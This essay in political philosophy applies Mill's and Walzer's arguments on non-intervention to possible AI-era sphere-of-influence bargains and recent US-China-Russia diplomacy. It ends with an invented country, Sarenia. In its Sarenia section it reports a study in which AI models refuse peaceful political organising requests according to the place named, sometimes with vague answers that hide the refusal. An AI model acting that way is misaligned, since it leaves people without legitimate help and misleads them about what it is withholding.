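The British philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), asked whether a free country may help another people fight its own government. His answer was generally no if the rulers are native and rely only on native strength. He thought the only real test of a people's readiness for free institutions is whether enough of them are willing to "brave labour and danger for their liberation". If foreigners hand them their freedom, he argued, a general or a group of conspirators will soon take it away. He thought people who fight for freedom themselves grow attached to it and learn to put their country's interest above their own.

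Mill's prediction about what happens to liberated peoples has sometimes been wrong. Foreign armies occupied West Germany and Japan after 1945 and oversaw new constitutions, and both countries are still democracies. Mill also exempted "barbarians" from his rule against intervention, denying that they had any rights as nations. He had spent most of his working life at the East India Company, which governed much of India. The exemption let him condemn Russia's intervention in Hungary without condemning British rule over Indians.

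Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, revived Mill's argument in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), without the exemption. Walzer relies less on predictions and more on a right of self-determination, meaning a people's right to become free by its own efforts if it can. Non-intervention protects that attempt from foreigners but does not guarantee its success. He accepts the harsh consequence that people whose revolt fails generally have no right to foreign rescue, even from bloody repression.

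However, neither writer asked foreigners to keep silent. Mill allowed a free country to give rebels "the moral support of its opinion". Replying to his critics in *The Moral Standing of States*, Walzer (1980) explained that he was concerned with military intervention and did not mean to rule out all diplomatic and economic pressure. A foreign army can take over a people's struggle and decide its outcome, whereas a news broadcast leaves listeners to decide what to do. Foreign funding falls somewhere between, because a movement that relies on it may stop looking for supporters at home.

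### Hungary in 1849

Mill made an exception for people held down by foreigners, and his example was Hungary. In 1848 Hungarian liberals won home rule within the Austrian Empire. When Austria sent an army to take back control, the Hungarians defeated it and declared independence in April 1849. The Austrian emperor asked Tsar Nicholas I for help, and that summer a Russian army invaded and ended the revolution.

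Mill doubted that Britain should have joined the Hungarians while they were fighting Austria alone. But once Russia intervened, he thought it would have been "honourable and virtuous" for Britain to declare that if Russia helped the wrong side, Britain would help the right one. A people can love freedom and still lose to a much stronger foreign army, so its defeat doesn't show whether it is ready to govern itself. Helping such a people restores a balance that another power has upset. Walzer calls this counter-intervention, and adds that the helper should roughly match what the other side's foreign backer is doing and should not try to win the war itself.

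Mill counts "every government which maintains itself by foreign support" as a foreign yoke. János Kádár's government in Hungary met that description in November 1956. In such a country, the dominant power has already backed the rulers with troops, money and threats. If the rival power stays out, the rulers keep that advantage, so staying out is not neutral between them and the people.

Mill also insisted that non-intervention is a legitimate moral principle only if every government accepts it. If only free countries observe it, he argued, despots can still help one another, while nobody may help the people fighting them. A sphere bargain does not meet his condition, even though both rivals make the same promise, because each promises to stay out of only the other's sphere and goes on interfering in its own.

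It can be hard to tell whether foreign support is what keeps a government in power. Czechoslovakia had no Soviet garrison before August 1968, and Poland's own army crushed Solidarity in 1981. The threat of a Soviet invasion may have kept both regimes in power, but a threat leaves little evidence of its effect when it works and doesn't have to be carried out. Some of the best evidence came only in 1989, when communist governments fell one after another once Gorbachev had made clear that Soviet troops would not save them.

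In *Intervention and Collective Self-Determination*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (1996) distinguishes having a state from controlling one's own affairs. He gives the example of Czechs and Poles during the Cold War, who had states but were not self-determining in any robust sense because the Soviet Union dominated them. He sees the right of self-determination as mainly a right to control one's own affairs. A promise to respect Poland's sovereignty could therefore protect its government without protecting Poles' self-determination.

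McMahan also doubts that a contest is fair just because foreign armies stay away. A government can tax people, control information and receive aid from abroad before its opponents have organised. Walzer lets foreigners help a government in the early stages of a revolt, but requires rebels to prove their strength before foreigners can help them. McMahan objects that the government may use its foreign help to crush the rebels before they can do so. He would also allow outsiders to correct other arbitrary advantages, such as the stocks of Yugoslav army weapons that gave Bosnian Serbs far more power than their numbers alone would have. His criticism of Walzer is fair, but a general rule allowing outsiders to correct such advantages could justify intervention in almost any civil war between unequal sides.

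### When helping is just but too dangerous

Lord Palmerston, the British foreign secretary in 1849, did not recognise the Hungarian government. He thought Europe needed a strong Austria to keep the balance of power. Austria's prime minister, Prince Schwarzenberg, had an argument ready in case Palmerston changed his mind. He wrote to his ambassador in London that Britain put down revolts in its own empire, including Ireland, with great bloodshed, and that it was not for Austria to blame Britain for this. He expected Britain not to blame Austria either.

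Walzer rejects this reasoning. He argues that the United States may have been prudent to accept a Soviet sphere in Eastern Europe, but that this gave it no right to a free hand in its own sphere. An agreement between two powers to overlook each other's repression does not make that repression just.

Walzer accepts that an otherwise just intervention becomes unjust if it exposes third parties to terrible risks. He thinks a government must also consider the risks to its own citizens and to the people it wants to help. He thinks that Mill's exception fits the Hungary of 1956 precisely, but that an American threat of atomic war would have been morally irresponsible. Hungarians therefore had a good claim to help, but nobody could safely send an army to help them. Because Walzer's limit depends on the size of the risk, it gives no reason to withhold help that is safe.

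Mill was more optimistic about the risks. He believed that Britain and France together could have kept Russia out of Hungary in 1849. Instead, he pointed out, they had to fight Russia five years later, in the Crimean War, without Hungary as an ally. He may have been right that staying out only postponed a war. But the Crimean War grew out of a dispute over the Ottoman Empire, and opposing Russia over Hungary could just as easily have started a war sooner.

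### Does a tyranny have a right to be left alone?

Some of Walzer's critics think he gives states too much protection. In *Just War and Human Rights* (1980), the philosopher David Luban rejects the idea that all states have a duty not to intervene in one another's affairs. According to Walzer's summary, Luban would permit a war to defend basic rights to security and subsistence if it did not do disproportionate harm, but not a war for the sake of democracy. In a later article, *The Romance of the Nation State*, Luban calls the unified nation-state a myth that glosses over class conflict, violence and repression.

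In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), the political theorist Charles Beitz attacked the comparison between states and persons. We leave adults alone because they can choose their own aims, but a state has no mind of its own. Beitz also rejects the view that a state is a free association of its citizens, so that coercing it means coercing them, because hardly anyone has agreed to be governed. Most people are born under a government and cannot easily leave. If coercion without consent is wrong when foreigners do it, it should also be wrong when a government does it. Beitz therefore thinks that a government may coerce people where foreigners may not only if its institutions are just. An unjust government has no right of its own to be left alone, though outsiders may still have practical reasons to stay away, such as that they are seldom impartial and often misjudge what people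 need.

Walzer answers that a government can be illegitimate to its own citizens even though foreigners must not attack it. Citizens may rebel against a tyrant, but they may also decide that rebellion is too risky, or that they prefer a familiar government. Foreigners know too little to make that decision for them, so they should presume that there is some "fit" between a people and its government unless its absence is "radically apparent". He counts massacre, enslavement, mass expulsion and some struggles for national independence as cases where the lack of fit is apparent.

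Walzer illustrates this with a thought experiment in which Algerian revolutionaries have promised a secular democracy but produced a repressive religious dictatorship with deep roots in the country's culture. Sweden has a chemical that, if added to the Algerian water supply, would painlessly turn everyone into a Swedish-style social democrat. Walzer prefers Swedish politics but is certain that the Swedes should not use the chemical. The example supports him on one point, since most people would object to using it even though nobody dies. But the chemical also wipes out people's existing beliefs, which sending them a banned book does not.

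Walzer's real example is Nicaragua. In September 1978 the left-wing Sandinista rebels lost their first campaign against the dictator Anastasio Somoza, and Luban thought foreigners should have rescued them. Walzer points out that the rebels spent the following months negotiating with other opponents of Somoza and had to say what kind of government they wanted. They won the next summer with a broader coalition. If a foreign army had intervened in 1978, it would have cut those negotiations short and chosen the winners itself.

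Nicaragua was not a closed political arena, however, because it lay in the American sphere and the United States had trained and armed Somoza's National Guard for decades. Walzer notes that the Sandinistas asked foreigners only for equipment to match what the government was getting, which his rule of counter-intervention would allow. His presumption of "fit" is also at its weakest inside a sphere, because foreigners can see another state's tanks in a capital without understanding the country's whole culture.

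### Bargaining with other people's claims

One can favour non-intervention and still object to agreements between powers to divide up spheres of influence. The British politician Richard Cobden opposed interfering in other countries' affairs. But in an 1859 speech, excerpted in Liberty Fund's *Cobden on the principle of non-intervention in the affairs of other countries*, he also opposed any repeat of the Congress of Vienna, where the great powers had redrawn the map of Europe in 1815. He condemned treaties that "apportion the people to different rulers" with no regard for their wishes. Similarly, under the law of treaties, two states cannot impose obligations on a third without its consent. But that rule protects states rather than their people, and a government installed by the dominant power will readily consent on its people's behalf.

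A defender of the bargain can reply that the rival takes nothing from these people by promising not to help them, because it never owed them help. This is partly right, since a passer-by may have no duty to jump into a dangerous river to save a stranger. But it would be wrong for the passer-by to take money from the person holding the stranger under water in return for walking on.

What the rival receives therefore matters. If it gets a real reduction in the risk of nuclear war, the people in the sphere share the benefit. If it gets a trade agreement, or freedom to act as it likes in its own sphere, they bear the burden while others benefit. Hendrickson argues that political settlements often require parties to a conflict to waive claims of justice. In a sphere agreement, though, the powers also waive the claims of people who are not parties to the bargain.

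A promise not to interfere also does more harm than a refusal to help. A government that refuses to help may later change its mind, but a credible promise frees the ruler from worrying about that.

One way to judge a bargain is to ask whether the people inside the sphere could reasonably accept it if they knew the risks. Many Hungarians in 1956 might have agreed that nobody should fight a nuclear war over their country, but it is much harder to see why they would have agreed that foreigners should stop reporting on prisoners in Hungary.

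### The right to leave

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas offers a more general defence of leaving other communities alone. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) he pictures a free society as a group of islands in a sea of mutual toleration. Each community lives by its own rules, and no central authority forces the others' values on it, even if it treats its members harshly. He distrusts anyone who claims the moral authority to impose one way of life on everybody. However, he makes toleration conditional on members being free to leave. If people can leave but choose to stay, the community has some claim to their acceptance.

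Kukathas was mainly writing about communities within a society, but his condition is also a useful test for spheres of influence. The Soviet sphere did not meet it. More than two and a half million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and border guards shot many of those who tried to leave afterwards. Kukathas's defence of toleration therefore does not justify abandoning people whose rulers will not let them leave.

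Even an open border may not be enough. The philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that women in restrictive communities often have the most reason to leave but the least ability to do so, because they have had little schooling, married young or would lose their children. Kukathas replies that people can be free to leave even when they would lose a great deal by leaving. That may be true of what freedom means, but it makes staying weaker evidence that people have accepted their rulers. Prisoners, the very poor and people caring for elderly parents stay for other reasons. Departures can also help a ruler by removing opponents. In 1980 Fidel Castro let some 125,000 Cubans sail from the port of Mariel to Florida, including many of his opponents.

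People also need somewhere to go. In a 1992 article Kukathas himself wrote that the freedom to leave depends on a wider society that is open to those who want to join it. A rival that promises non-interference cannot make the dominant power open its border, but it can keep its own open. Governments have sometimes agreed to give up even that option. At Yalta in 1945 Britain and the United States agreed to return liberated Soviet citizens, and they sent some back by force. Hungary had a twenty-year-old agreement with East Germany to stop East Germans from crossing into Austria, and had to suspend it in September 1989 before it could let thousands of them through.

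## What might AI powers promise each other, and have they begun to?

Rival powers have usually left each other's spheres alone because they feared a war. AI could give them another reason. A government that expects its rival to gain an overwhelming advantage from AI may be tempted to attack first, and a believable promise of restraint could reduce that temptation. Researchers have proposed two such promises, one between the United States and China and one by the United States alone. Both would protect states without requiring their governments to treat their own people better. In 2025 and 2026 the United States, China and Russia issued statements that resemble parts of a bargain over spheres of influence, but no published text divides the world into AI spheres.

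### The fear of a decisive advantage

An AI power is a state, or a company with comparable reach, that controls the most capable AI systems and the computing hardware behind them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what might happen if the United States had AI that outperformed people at most or all mental tasks well before any other country did. The United States might use this AI to design new weapons, cripple another country's computer networks or sway its politics. Some writers think such a lead could amount to a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get one's way in every field of power indefinitely.

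Patell and Guest are not sure that such an advantage is possible, because the leading country would also have to limit retaliation to what it could bear, and its rivals may have nuclear weapons. But if a rival's leaders mistakenly believe that the United States will soon be able to destroy their country, they may start a war while they still can. Patell and Guest call using AI to destroy another country "trampling".

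A promise may prevent an attack even if the rival only half believes it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a rival loses 30 if it attacks now and 100 if the United States later tramples it. It does better to attack if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 30 per cent. That chance depends on whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would then trample its rivals. If the rival puts each of these at 70 per cent, the overall chance is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent, and it attacks. If American reassurance lowers only the last figure, from 70 to 60 per cent, the overall chance falls to about 29 per cent and the rival waits.

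The Cold War superpowers needed such promises less once each could answer an attack with nuclear weapons. A government that expects to lose this protection has to care much more about what its rival intends.

Companies build most of the leading American systems, which complicates any promise. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, a program from Google's British subsidiary DeepMind. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of the American state's. A pledge that covered only the US government would probably not reassure them.

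### A pact before anyone knows who will lead

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest that the United States and China commit in advance that whichever country first builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade, which would leave little time to negotiate once one country had pulled ahead.

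They argue that each government should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of controlling all of it. Both options give the same share on average, so the argument works only if a government values the first fifth more than the later ones. This is plausible, because the first fifth might be enough for security and great wealth.

Suppose, for example, that a government values a share at its square root. Everything is then worth 1, a guaranteed 20 per cent is worth about 0.45, and a 20 per cent chance of everything is worth 0.2. The government would prefer any guaranteed share above 4 per cent to that 20 per cent chance.

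Such preferences also leave room for a deal when both sides are overconfident. If the United States puts its chance of winning at 80 per cent and China puts its own at 40 per cent, at least one is wrong. Under the square-root rule, they would accept guaranteed shares of 64 and 16 per cent, leaving 20 per cent to spare. Governments that valued every extra share equally would demand 80 and 40 per cent, which adds up to 120 per cent. A leader who wanted supremacy for its own sake would also refuse the deal.

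Once one side has won, it no longer gains anything by sharing, so MacAskill and Moorhouse want the agreement to be binding. They think advanced AI could help monitor and enforce treaties. But the two governments would have to sign before they knew who was ahead, and the AI that could enforce the treaty might not exist until later. Effective enforcement would also risk lock-in, where a regime or set of values becomes extremely hard to change. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that such agreements could last indefinitely even if both parties came to regret them.

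### Why restraint is hard to prove

Patell and Guest ask what the United States could do without waiting for a treaty. Private assurances prove little because they require no sacrifice. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of costly signal, meaning an action that makes a promise easier to believe because it does require a sacrifice.

| Signal | When the United States pays | Example | Main weakness |
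|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would cost it its reputation | A dominant state may not need a good reputation |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money for research on making AI follow rules | An aggressive government would pay too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued spending on that research | An aggressive government would pay too |
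| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Assets that a third party holds | The assets may be worth too little |

Suppose an aggressive American government would gain 200 by trampling its rival and lose 50 in reputation by breaking a public pledge. It could make the pledge, wait until it had the advantage, break its word and still come out 150 ahead. The pledge would restrain the government only if breaking it meant losing at least 200. Paying 50 in advance would not restrain the government, because the money is gone either way and trampling still adds 200.

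A peaceful government and an aggressive one would both make the pledge, since both want to avoid an early war. In Patell and Guest's model, the pledge distinguishes between them only if the aggressive government would rather fight immediately than hold an advantage it could not use.

A penalty that is large today may also become small later, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. A government with a decisive advantage would depend less on allies and trading partners, and sums that now seem enormous might be trivial in an economy that AI had made many times larger. Patell and Guest also describe a type-shift problem, in which a state's intentions change. Voters may elect a different president, or the same officials may grow more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. In standard models of signalling, a state's aims stay fixed.

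Reducible costs are among the more promising signals. The United States could, for example, keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. But an aggressive United States might retake them by force, and Patell and Guest admit that the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

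They also suggest more ordinary steps, such as appointing officials with a record of restraint and giving Congress more say over first strikes and covert action. American law defines covert action as secret activity to influence "political, economic, or military conditions abroad", a definition that covers funding a banned trade union as well as sabotage. The proposals would give Congress earlier or fuller notice of covert action but would not ban it, so by themselves they would not stop the United States from secretly helping a movement like Solidarity.

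### Taking the option away

The United States could offer what Patell and Guest call a "foreclosure guarantee", a step that would leave it unable to trample anyone, so that its rivals would not have to guess at its intentions. For example, American developers might build AI that lacked the most dangerous abilities, or AI that refused to use them even when its operator asked. More speculatively, engineers might design weapons that could fire only in response to an attack.

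Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers state how their AI systems should behave and which they use in training. This would be consistent with American pledges in the United Nations Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, a 1972 joint statement with China. At a minimum, it would signal that the United States still valued the principle. If the training worked perfectly and covered every American system, none of them would help violate another country's sovereignty.

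Developers cannot yet make AI refuse reliably. A rival would also need proof that the systems it knew about were safe and that the United States had no others, which might require tracking computing hardware across the country. Even a peaceful system could contribute to research that later produced weapons. Each system would also have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same restriction. Patell and Guest warn that this requirement would make mistakes harder to correct, and that someone could use the same technique to lock in malicious principles.

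The wording of a promise not to interfere would matter as much as the engineering. The International Court of Justice treats coercion as the defining element of unlawful intervention. An AI system that followed this definition could help an exile write a news bulletin for listeners at home. But a government that regards criticism of its prisons as interference would want the system to refuse.

### Whose survival?

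Patell and Guest describe trampling as a threat to a country's "very survival" and also write of threats to its sovereignty. They do not distinguish the survival of a country from that of its regime or its people, although one can end without the others. East Germany ceased to exist in 1990, after its citizens had voted freely for parties that wanted to unite with West Germany. Its communist regime was also gone, but its people had lost neither their safety nor their political rights.

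In practice, a promise of restraint would probably have to protect regimes, because it is meant to prevent war and rulers decide whether to start one. Few of them would feel safe with a promise that spared their cities but allowed a foreign power to help overthrow them. Patell and Guest list AI-designed influence operations among the abilities that could frighten a rival. They give respect for sovereignty as an example of a reasonable demand, and they leave open how the United States could limit its commitments to such demands. But a ruler could invoke sovereignty to demand that Washington stop helping dissidents.

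By promising not to trample anyone, the United States would give up a chance to dominate others, which it never had a right to do. But promising not to support a ruler's opponents would make the United States safer by leaving those opponents worse off.

MacAskill and Moorhouse come somewhat closer to protecting people. Right after discussing the US-China pact, they suggest a similar agreement within a country. As long as nobody knows who will gain most from AI, almost everyone in the United States might agree that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. But they do not make this agreement a condition of the pact with China, and it would come too late for people whose rulers already allow no opposition.

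Neither proposal is a sphere bargain, because both cover only the rivals themselves and not the smaller countries around them. But a sphere bargain could be hard to distinguish from a promise between rivals. Beijing considers Taiwan part of China, so it could read a promise to respect Chinese sovereignty as a promise not to help the Taiwanese.

### The American strategy of 2025

No government has adopted either proposal, but the United States has announced a more general restraint. In the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), the Trump administration declares a "Predisposition to Non-Interventionism", though it adds that a country with so many interests cannot follow the principle rigidly. It wants good relations with other nations and does not intend to press democracy or other social reforms on countries with very different traditions. It also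 promises to stop "hectoring" the Gulf monarchies about how they govern. The chapter on Asia discusses trade, supply chains and Taiwan at length but does not mention human rights in China.

The administration takes a different approach to its own region. Under a "Trump Corollary" to the Monroe Doctrine, it intends to prevent outside competitors from stationing forces in the Western Hemisphere or owning "strategically vital assets" there. It will make aid and alliances depend on reducing hostile foreign influence, try to push out foreign companies that build infrastructure, and reward political parties and movements that share its principles. This is a claim to a full sphere of influence. In January 2026, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Russia and China condemned the operation but did not intervene.

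The strategy is mixed on whether the United States would leave other powers' spheres alone in return. The White House calls the outsized influence of larger nations "a timeless truth of international relations". It also wants, as Moscow has long demanded, to end the perception of NATO as "a perpetually expanding alliance". But it promises to keep rivals from dominating the world and, in some cases, their own regions. It makes deterring a war over Taiwan a priority, "ideally by preserving military overmatch".

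It also does not propose to divide the market for AI. The White House describes a contest for customers and allies, with no agreed boundary. The stated aim is for American technology and standards, particularly in AI, to "drive the world forward". It presents the Gulf states' support for American AI as a success, and argues that every country should have to choose between an "American-led world" and a parallel one under the influence of distant powers.

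### China's red lines and the Washington summit

On 23 September 2026, as President Xi Jinping set out for Washington, the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, published a warning in the Communist Party newspaper, *People's Daily*. Radio Free Asia's *Uyghur rights advocate blasts China’s ‘red lines’ warning ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) quotes his list of four "red lines" that "cannot be challenged": Taiwan, "democracy and human rights", China's development path and system, and its right to development. He also told the United States to stop citing forced labour, among other things, as a pretext for holding China back.

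Xie was asking for more than international law requires, because making human rights a red line could rule out even public criticism. By including China's political system, he made clear that Beijing wants foreigners to respect the regime as well as the country.

In the same article, Xie warned against a "silicon curtain" and an AI version of "Star Wars", the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, according to Wu (2026) in *習近平訪美 謝鋒劃四條紅線、台灣問題列首*, a report for the Taiwanese site Newtalk. Xi had given President Joe Biden the same four red lines in November 2024, so Beijing did not draw them up as a condition for this summit. The United States has no equivalent list, as Garekar (2026) points out in *China has laid out its red lines; what are America’s?*.

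Rebiya Kadeer, an exiled Uyghur leader, told Radio Free Asia that several members of Congress had asked President Trump to demand the release of Uyghur prisoners, including the scholars Ilham Tohti and Rahile Dawut. She thought Beijing issued its warning to pressure him. Kadeer knows from her own case how governments trade over prisoners. China released her in March 2005, shortly before a visit by the American secretary of state, and the United States dropped plans for a United Nations resolution criticising China's record.

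At the summit, the two presidents agreed to build a relationship of "strategic stability based on respect, fairness and reciprocity", as People's Daily Online's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) describes it. Beijing may take "respect" to include respect for its red lines, but the phrase does not commit Washington to anything definite.

The practical results were narrower. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the governments would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. They also launched a regular dialogue on AI, though ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that they left Taiwan and their technological competition unresolved. An incident channel, like the emergency link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963,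 could prevent a war that neither side wants without requiring either government to abandon anyone.

### Shenzhen and the comparison with Yalta

Xi, Trump and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first time the three countries' leaders had met as a group. Before the meeting, many commentators had compared it with the Yalta conference of 1945, and Russians were especially keen on the comparison. In the German Marshall Fund's *What the Yalta Comparison Really Reveals About Shenzhen*, Beniamino Irdi quotes Pyotr Tolstoy, who heads the Russian parliament's foreign affairs committee, calling the meeting a "new Yalta". In Moscow, Irdi writes, Yalta stands for recognised Soviet control over half of Europe.

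The three governments did have regional ambitions that they might have traded. According to Sun's *Shenzhen Is Not Yalta* (2026), Russia wanted recognition of its claim to four Ukrainian regions and a guarantee that Ukraine would stay out of Western security structures; the United States claimed primacy in the Western Hemisphere; and China wanted less American military pressure in East Asia and more Russian deference to its interests in Central Asia. Sun doubted that these aims were compatible and expected the governments and peoples concerned to object to any deal.

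He also recalls a part of Yalta that fits the idea of a sphere bargain better than the conference's declaration on free elections does. Roosevelt wanted the Soviet Union to join the war against Japan. In return, Stalin obtained promises about Outer Mongolia and privileges in north-eastern China, although the Chinese government was not at the conference.

The leaders at Shenzhen agreed on nothing comparable. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, which has only four points. The leaders committed to reforming the United Nations, announced plans to produce more refined petroleum, and agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. They did not mention Ukraine, Taiwan, AI or spheres of influence.

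The remaining point concerns the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. The leaders declared that "state consent and respect for immunities of State officials" were paramount, and that the Court and similar bodies "must not abuse their jurisdiction". None of the three countries is a member, but the Court can try their citizens for crimes committed in a country that accepts its authority. Ukraine had accepted it when the judges issued a warrant for Putin in 2023 over the deportation of Ukrainian children. If the Court needed the consent of the accused official's own state, it could rarely try a sitting ruler.

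This clause is the closest the three came to promising mutual non-interference. In the German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi-Putin Trilateral*, Bonnie Glaser reads it as a shared preference for "shielding leaders from international legal accountability". Her reading is convincing, but the clause does not record an exchange, because each leader endorsed a position that already suited him and gave nothing up. Putin already rejected the warrant, and the United States had already imposed sanctions on the Court. In 2014, Russia and China had vetoed an attempt to refer the war in Syria to the Court.

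Glaser rejects the comparison with Yalta because the leaders "did not carve spheres of influence or settle the fate of third countries". O'Neill (2026), in *Trump Got His Yalta Photograph, But Little Else*, agrees and notes that the meeting lasted less than 90 minutes. Irdi calls the result symbolism without substance, though he considers the three leaders' ideological alignment historic. Glaser also thinks the meeting helped Beijing present the three countries as the managers of international security and everyone else as bystanders. That impression could matter later.

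### Is there a tacit bargain?

The American and Chinese statements of 2025 and 2026 could still be signs of an unwritten understanding. The Trump administration claims the Western Hemisphere as its sphere of influence and has become quieter about how other governments treat their people, as Beijing demands. In a tacit bargain, however, each side's restraint should depend on the other's. The White House is just as tolerant of the Gulf monarchies, American partners with no comparable sphere to concede. Its restraint therefore looks more like a general preference than part of a deal with China.

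American controls on technology are further evidence of rivalry. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Trump loosened the restrictions in December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200 chips in return for a share of the revenue. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that the September talks left technology restrictions for later negotiations. These controls suggest that Washington has not accepted anything like the sharing that MacAskill and Moorhouse propose. They are weaker evidence about non-interference, because a government can slow down a rival's industry and still ignore the rival's dissidents. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc while leaving Hungary and Czechoslovakia under Moscow's control.

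American policy in Europe contradicts the principle of non-interventionism more openly. The White House accuses European governments of suppressing opposition, welcomes the growing influence of "patriotic European parties", and makes "cultivating resistance" to Europe's current course a priority. This would breach a universal promise to stay out of other countries' politics, but not a bargain with Russia or China to stay out of each other's spheres, because most of these governments are on the American side.

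The appeals from members of Congress are better evidence against a bargain of silence, because they concern prisoners inside China and Beijing cannot easily buy off hundreds of legislators. Radio Free Asia, which stopped producing news in October 2025, had also resumed publishing in time to interview Kadeer. But a president can ignore Congress's appeals, and an English-language interview on a website does little for people behind Chinese censorship.

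The United States and China depend on each other's trade so much that they would find it hard to withdraw into separate spheres, but each also has something to offer for the other's silence. In September the two governments extended their trade truce by only two months. American officials said that China was buying the 25 million tons of soybeans it had promised, but was behind on other farm goods and on deliveries of rare earths, metals that many advanced products require. An American president who needed rare earths could decide not to mention Ilham Tohti, without any written agreement.

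The lack of a published text therefore does not rule out a private understanding. Churchill and Stalin agreed on their percentages in October 1944, but the public did not read Churchill's account until his memoirs appeared nine years later.

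## Would such a promise leave people without outside allies?

A promise between AI powers that banned only attacks and sabotage would leave room for most peaceful help. But a strictly enforced promise that covered every kind of support could leave people in a dependent country with few allies beyond private groups and smaller states. AI could make such a promise easier to enforce than Cold War understandings were, and could let rulers manage with fewer soldiers and workers. But AI could also make outside help cheaper and easier to hide. Nobody has tried such a promise, so any example has to be imagined.

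### A country that runs on another power's AI

Sarenia is an invented country of eight million people beside a large AI power. Its tax office, schools, hospitals and police run on the neighbour's AI systems, and most people have the neighbour's assistant on their phones. The neighbour, which is the dominant power, has kept Sarenia's president in office for fifteen years without a free election. A peaceful union of teachers and nurses is campaigning for one, and the police have just arrested its leader. The rival is a second AI power across the sea, whose government, companies and citizens could help the union.

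Real countries have reasons to accept some of this dependence. According to OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), only a few countries can build the most capable models themselves. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* reports a widespread view that full self-sufficiency is unfeasible, so governments mostly try to manage their reliance on American and Chinese technology. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* (2026) says that countries like India need assured access to AI but risk depending on foreigners for it. An analyst quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) warned of a "Huawei model on steroids", in which poorer countries rely on Chinese infrastructure that does not work with American systems.

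The AI assistant on its members' phones would be the union's first problem. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI models with political requests that were identical except for the place. The four Chinese models refused 86 per cent of requests about China, 24 per cent of those about another country and 28.5 per cent of those about a fictional one. One of them, Kimi, drew up a detailed plan for a lawful petition in a Canadian city. For Chinese cities, it pointed the user to official channels instead.

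The Chinese models refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests that only expressed a political view (about 60 per cent compared with 33 per cent). They even refused 54 per cent of requests to mobilise people peacefully in support of the government. In Chinese, the models were more likely to give a vague or heavily qualified answer than to refuse outright, so a user might not realise that they were withholding help.

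Chinese regulation requires AI providers to restrict content that threatens state power, but Liu and colleagues do not claim that it caused these refusals. An earlier study, *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), found that the country concerned made no difference to refusals. Its prompts came from existing controversial or censored material. Liu and colleagues tested this point better by changing only the place in otherwise identical requests.

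The rival's models might refuse almost as often. The American models that Liu and colleagues tested refused 23 per cent of the requests about China and none of the same requests about another country. Their developers may have wanted to protect users, but a refusal would still leave a Sarenian nurse without an answer.

### What AI changes on each rung

AI would help both the union's allies and its opponents, but the dominant power would have the advantage of running the systems inside Sarenia.

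| Rung | What AI makes easier for an outside ally | What the dominant power can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Public criticism | Translating testimony and searching court records for abuses | Keep the criticism out of its assistant's answers and spread forged testimony |
| Broadcasting and information | Producing news in local languages and answering listeners' questions | Block foreign services and trace the people who use them |
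| Asylum | Preparing applications and translating interviews | Recognise faces at the border and cancel digital identity papers |
| Money and equipment | Checking recipients, and training activists at very low cost | Trace and freeze digital payments |
| Sanctions | Finding the real owners of shell companies | Replace the lost trade and technology |
| Covert action | Finding weaknesses in government networks | Search those networks for intruders day and night |
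| Armed force | Planning attacks and piloting drones | Do the same from much closer |

Advice could change the most. Training had the best record of any outside support in Chenoweth and Stephan's study, but it was rare. An AI system could coach thousands of Sarenians at once, in their own language, on keeping a march peaceful or recording an arrest. It might not work as well as in-person training, where activists also learn to trust one another. The Chinese models also refused to help with organising more often than they refused any other kind of request.

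Secure communication would depend on who controls the phone. Encryption protects a message as it travels between phones, but an assistant that can read the screen can read the message before the phone encrypts it. The union would need phones without the dominant power's assistant, and carrying one might attract police attention. The government could also cut off internet access, as Iran did for about a week in November 2019. A model downloaded to a laptop could still translate and give advice during a shutdown, but it could not carry messages.

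The rival would have less to threaten Sarenia with, because it can withdraw only what it supplies. If Sarenia buys its AI, chips and computing services from the dominant power, losing access to the rival's would do the president little harm.

### The union under three kinds of promise

If the two powers have made no bargain, the rival's foreign minister names the union's leader in speeches, and its diplomats ask to attend the trial. Its aid agency pays for a news service that Sarenians can put questions to in their own language. The dominant power blocks the service, and the service's engineers keep moving it to new addresses. The president may still send the union's leader to prison, but has to consider how the rival would respond. This support also carries risks for the union. The president can call its members foreign agents, and the rival may care more about embarrassing the dominant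 power than about elections in Sarenia. The rival is also free to move on to sabotage, which could bring the two powers closer to war.

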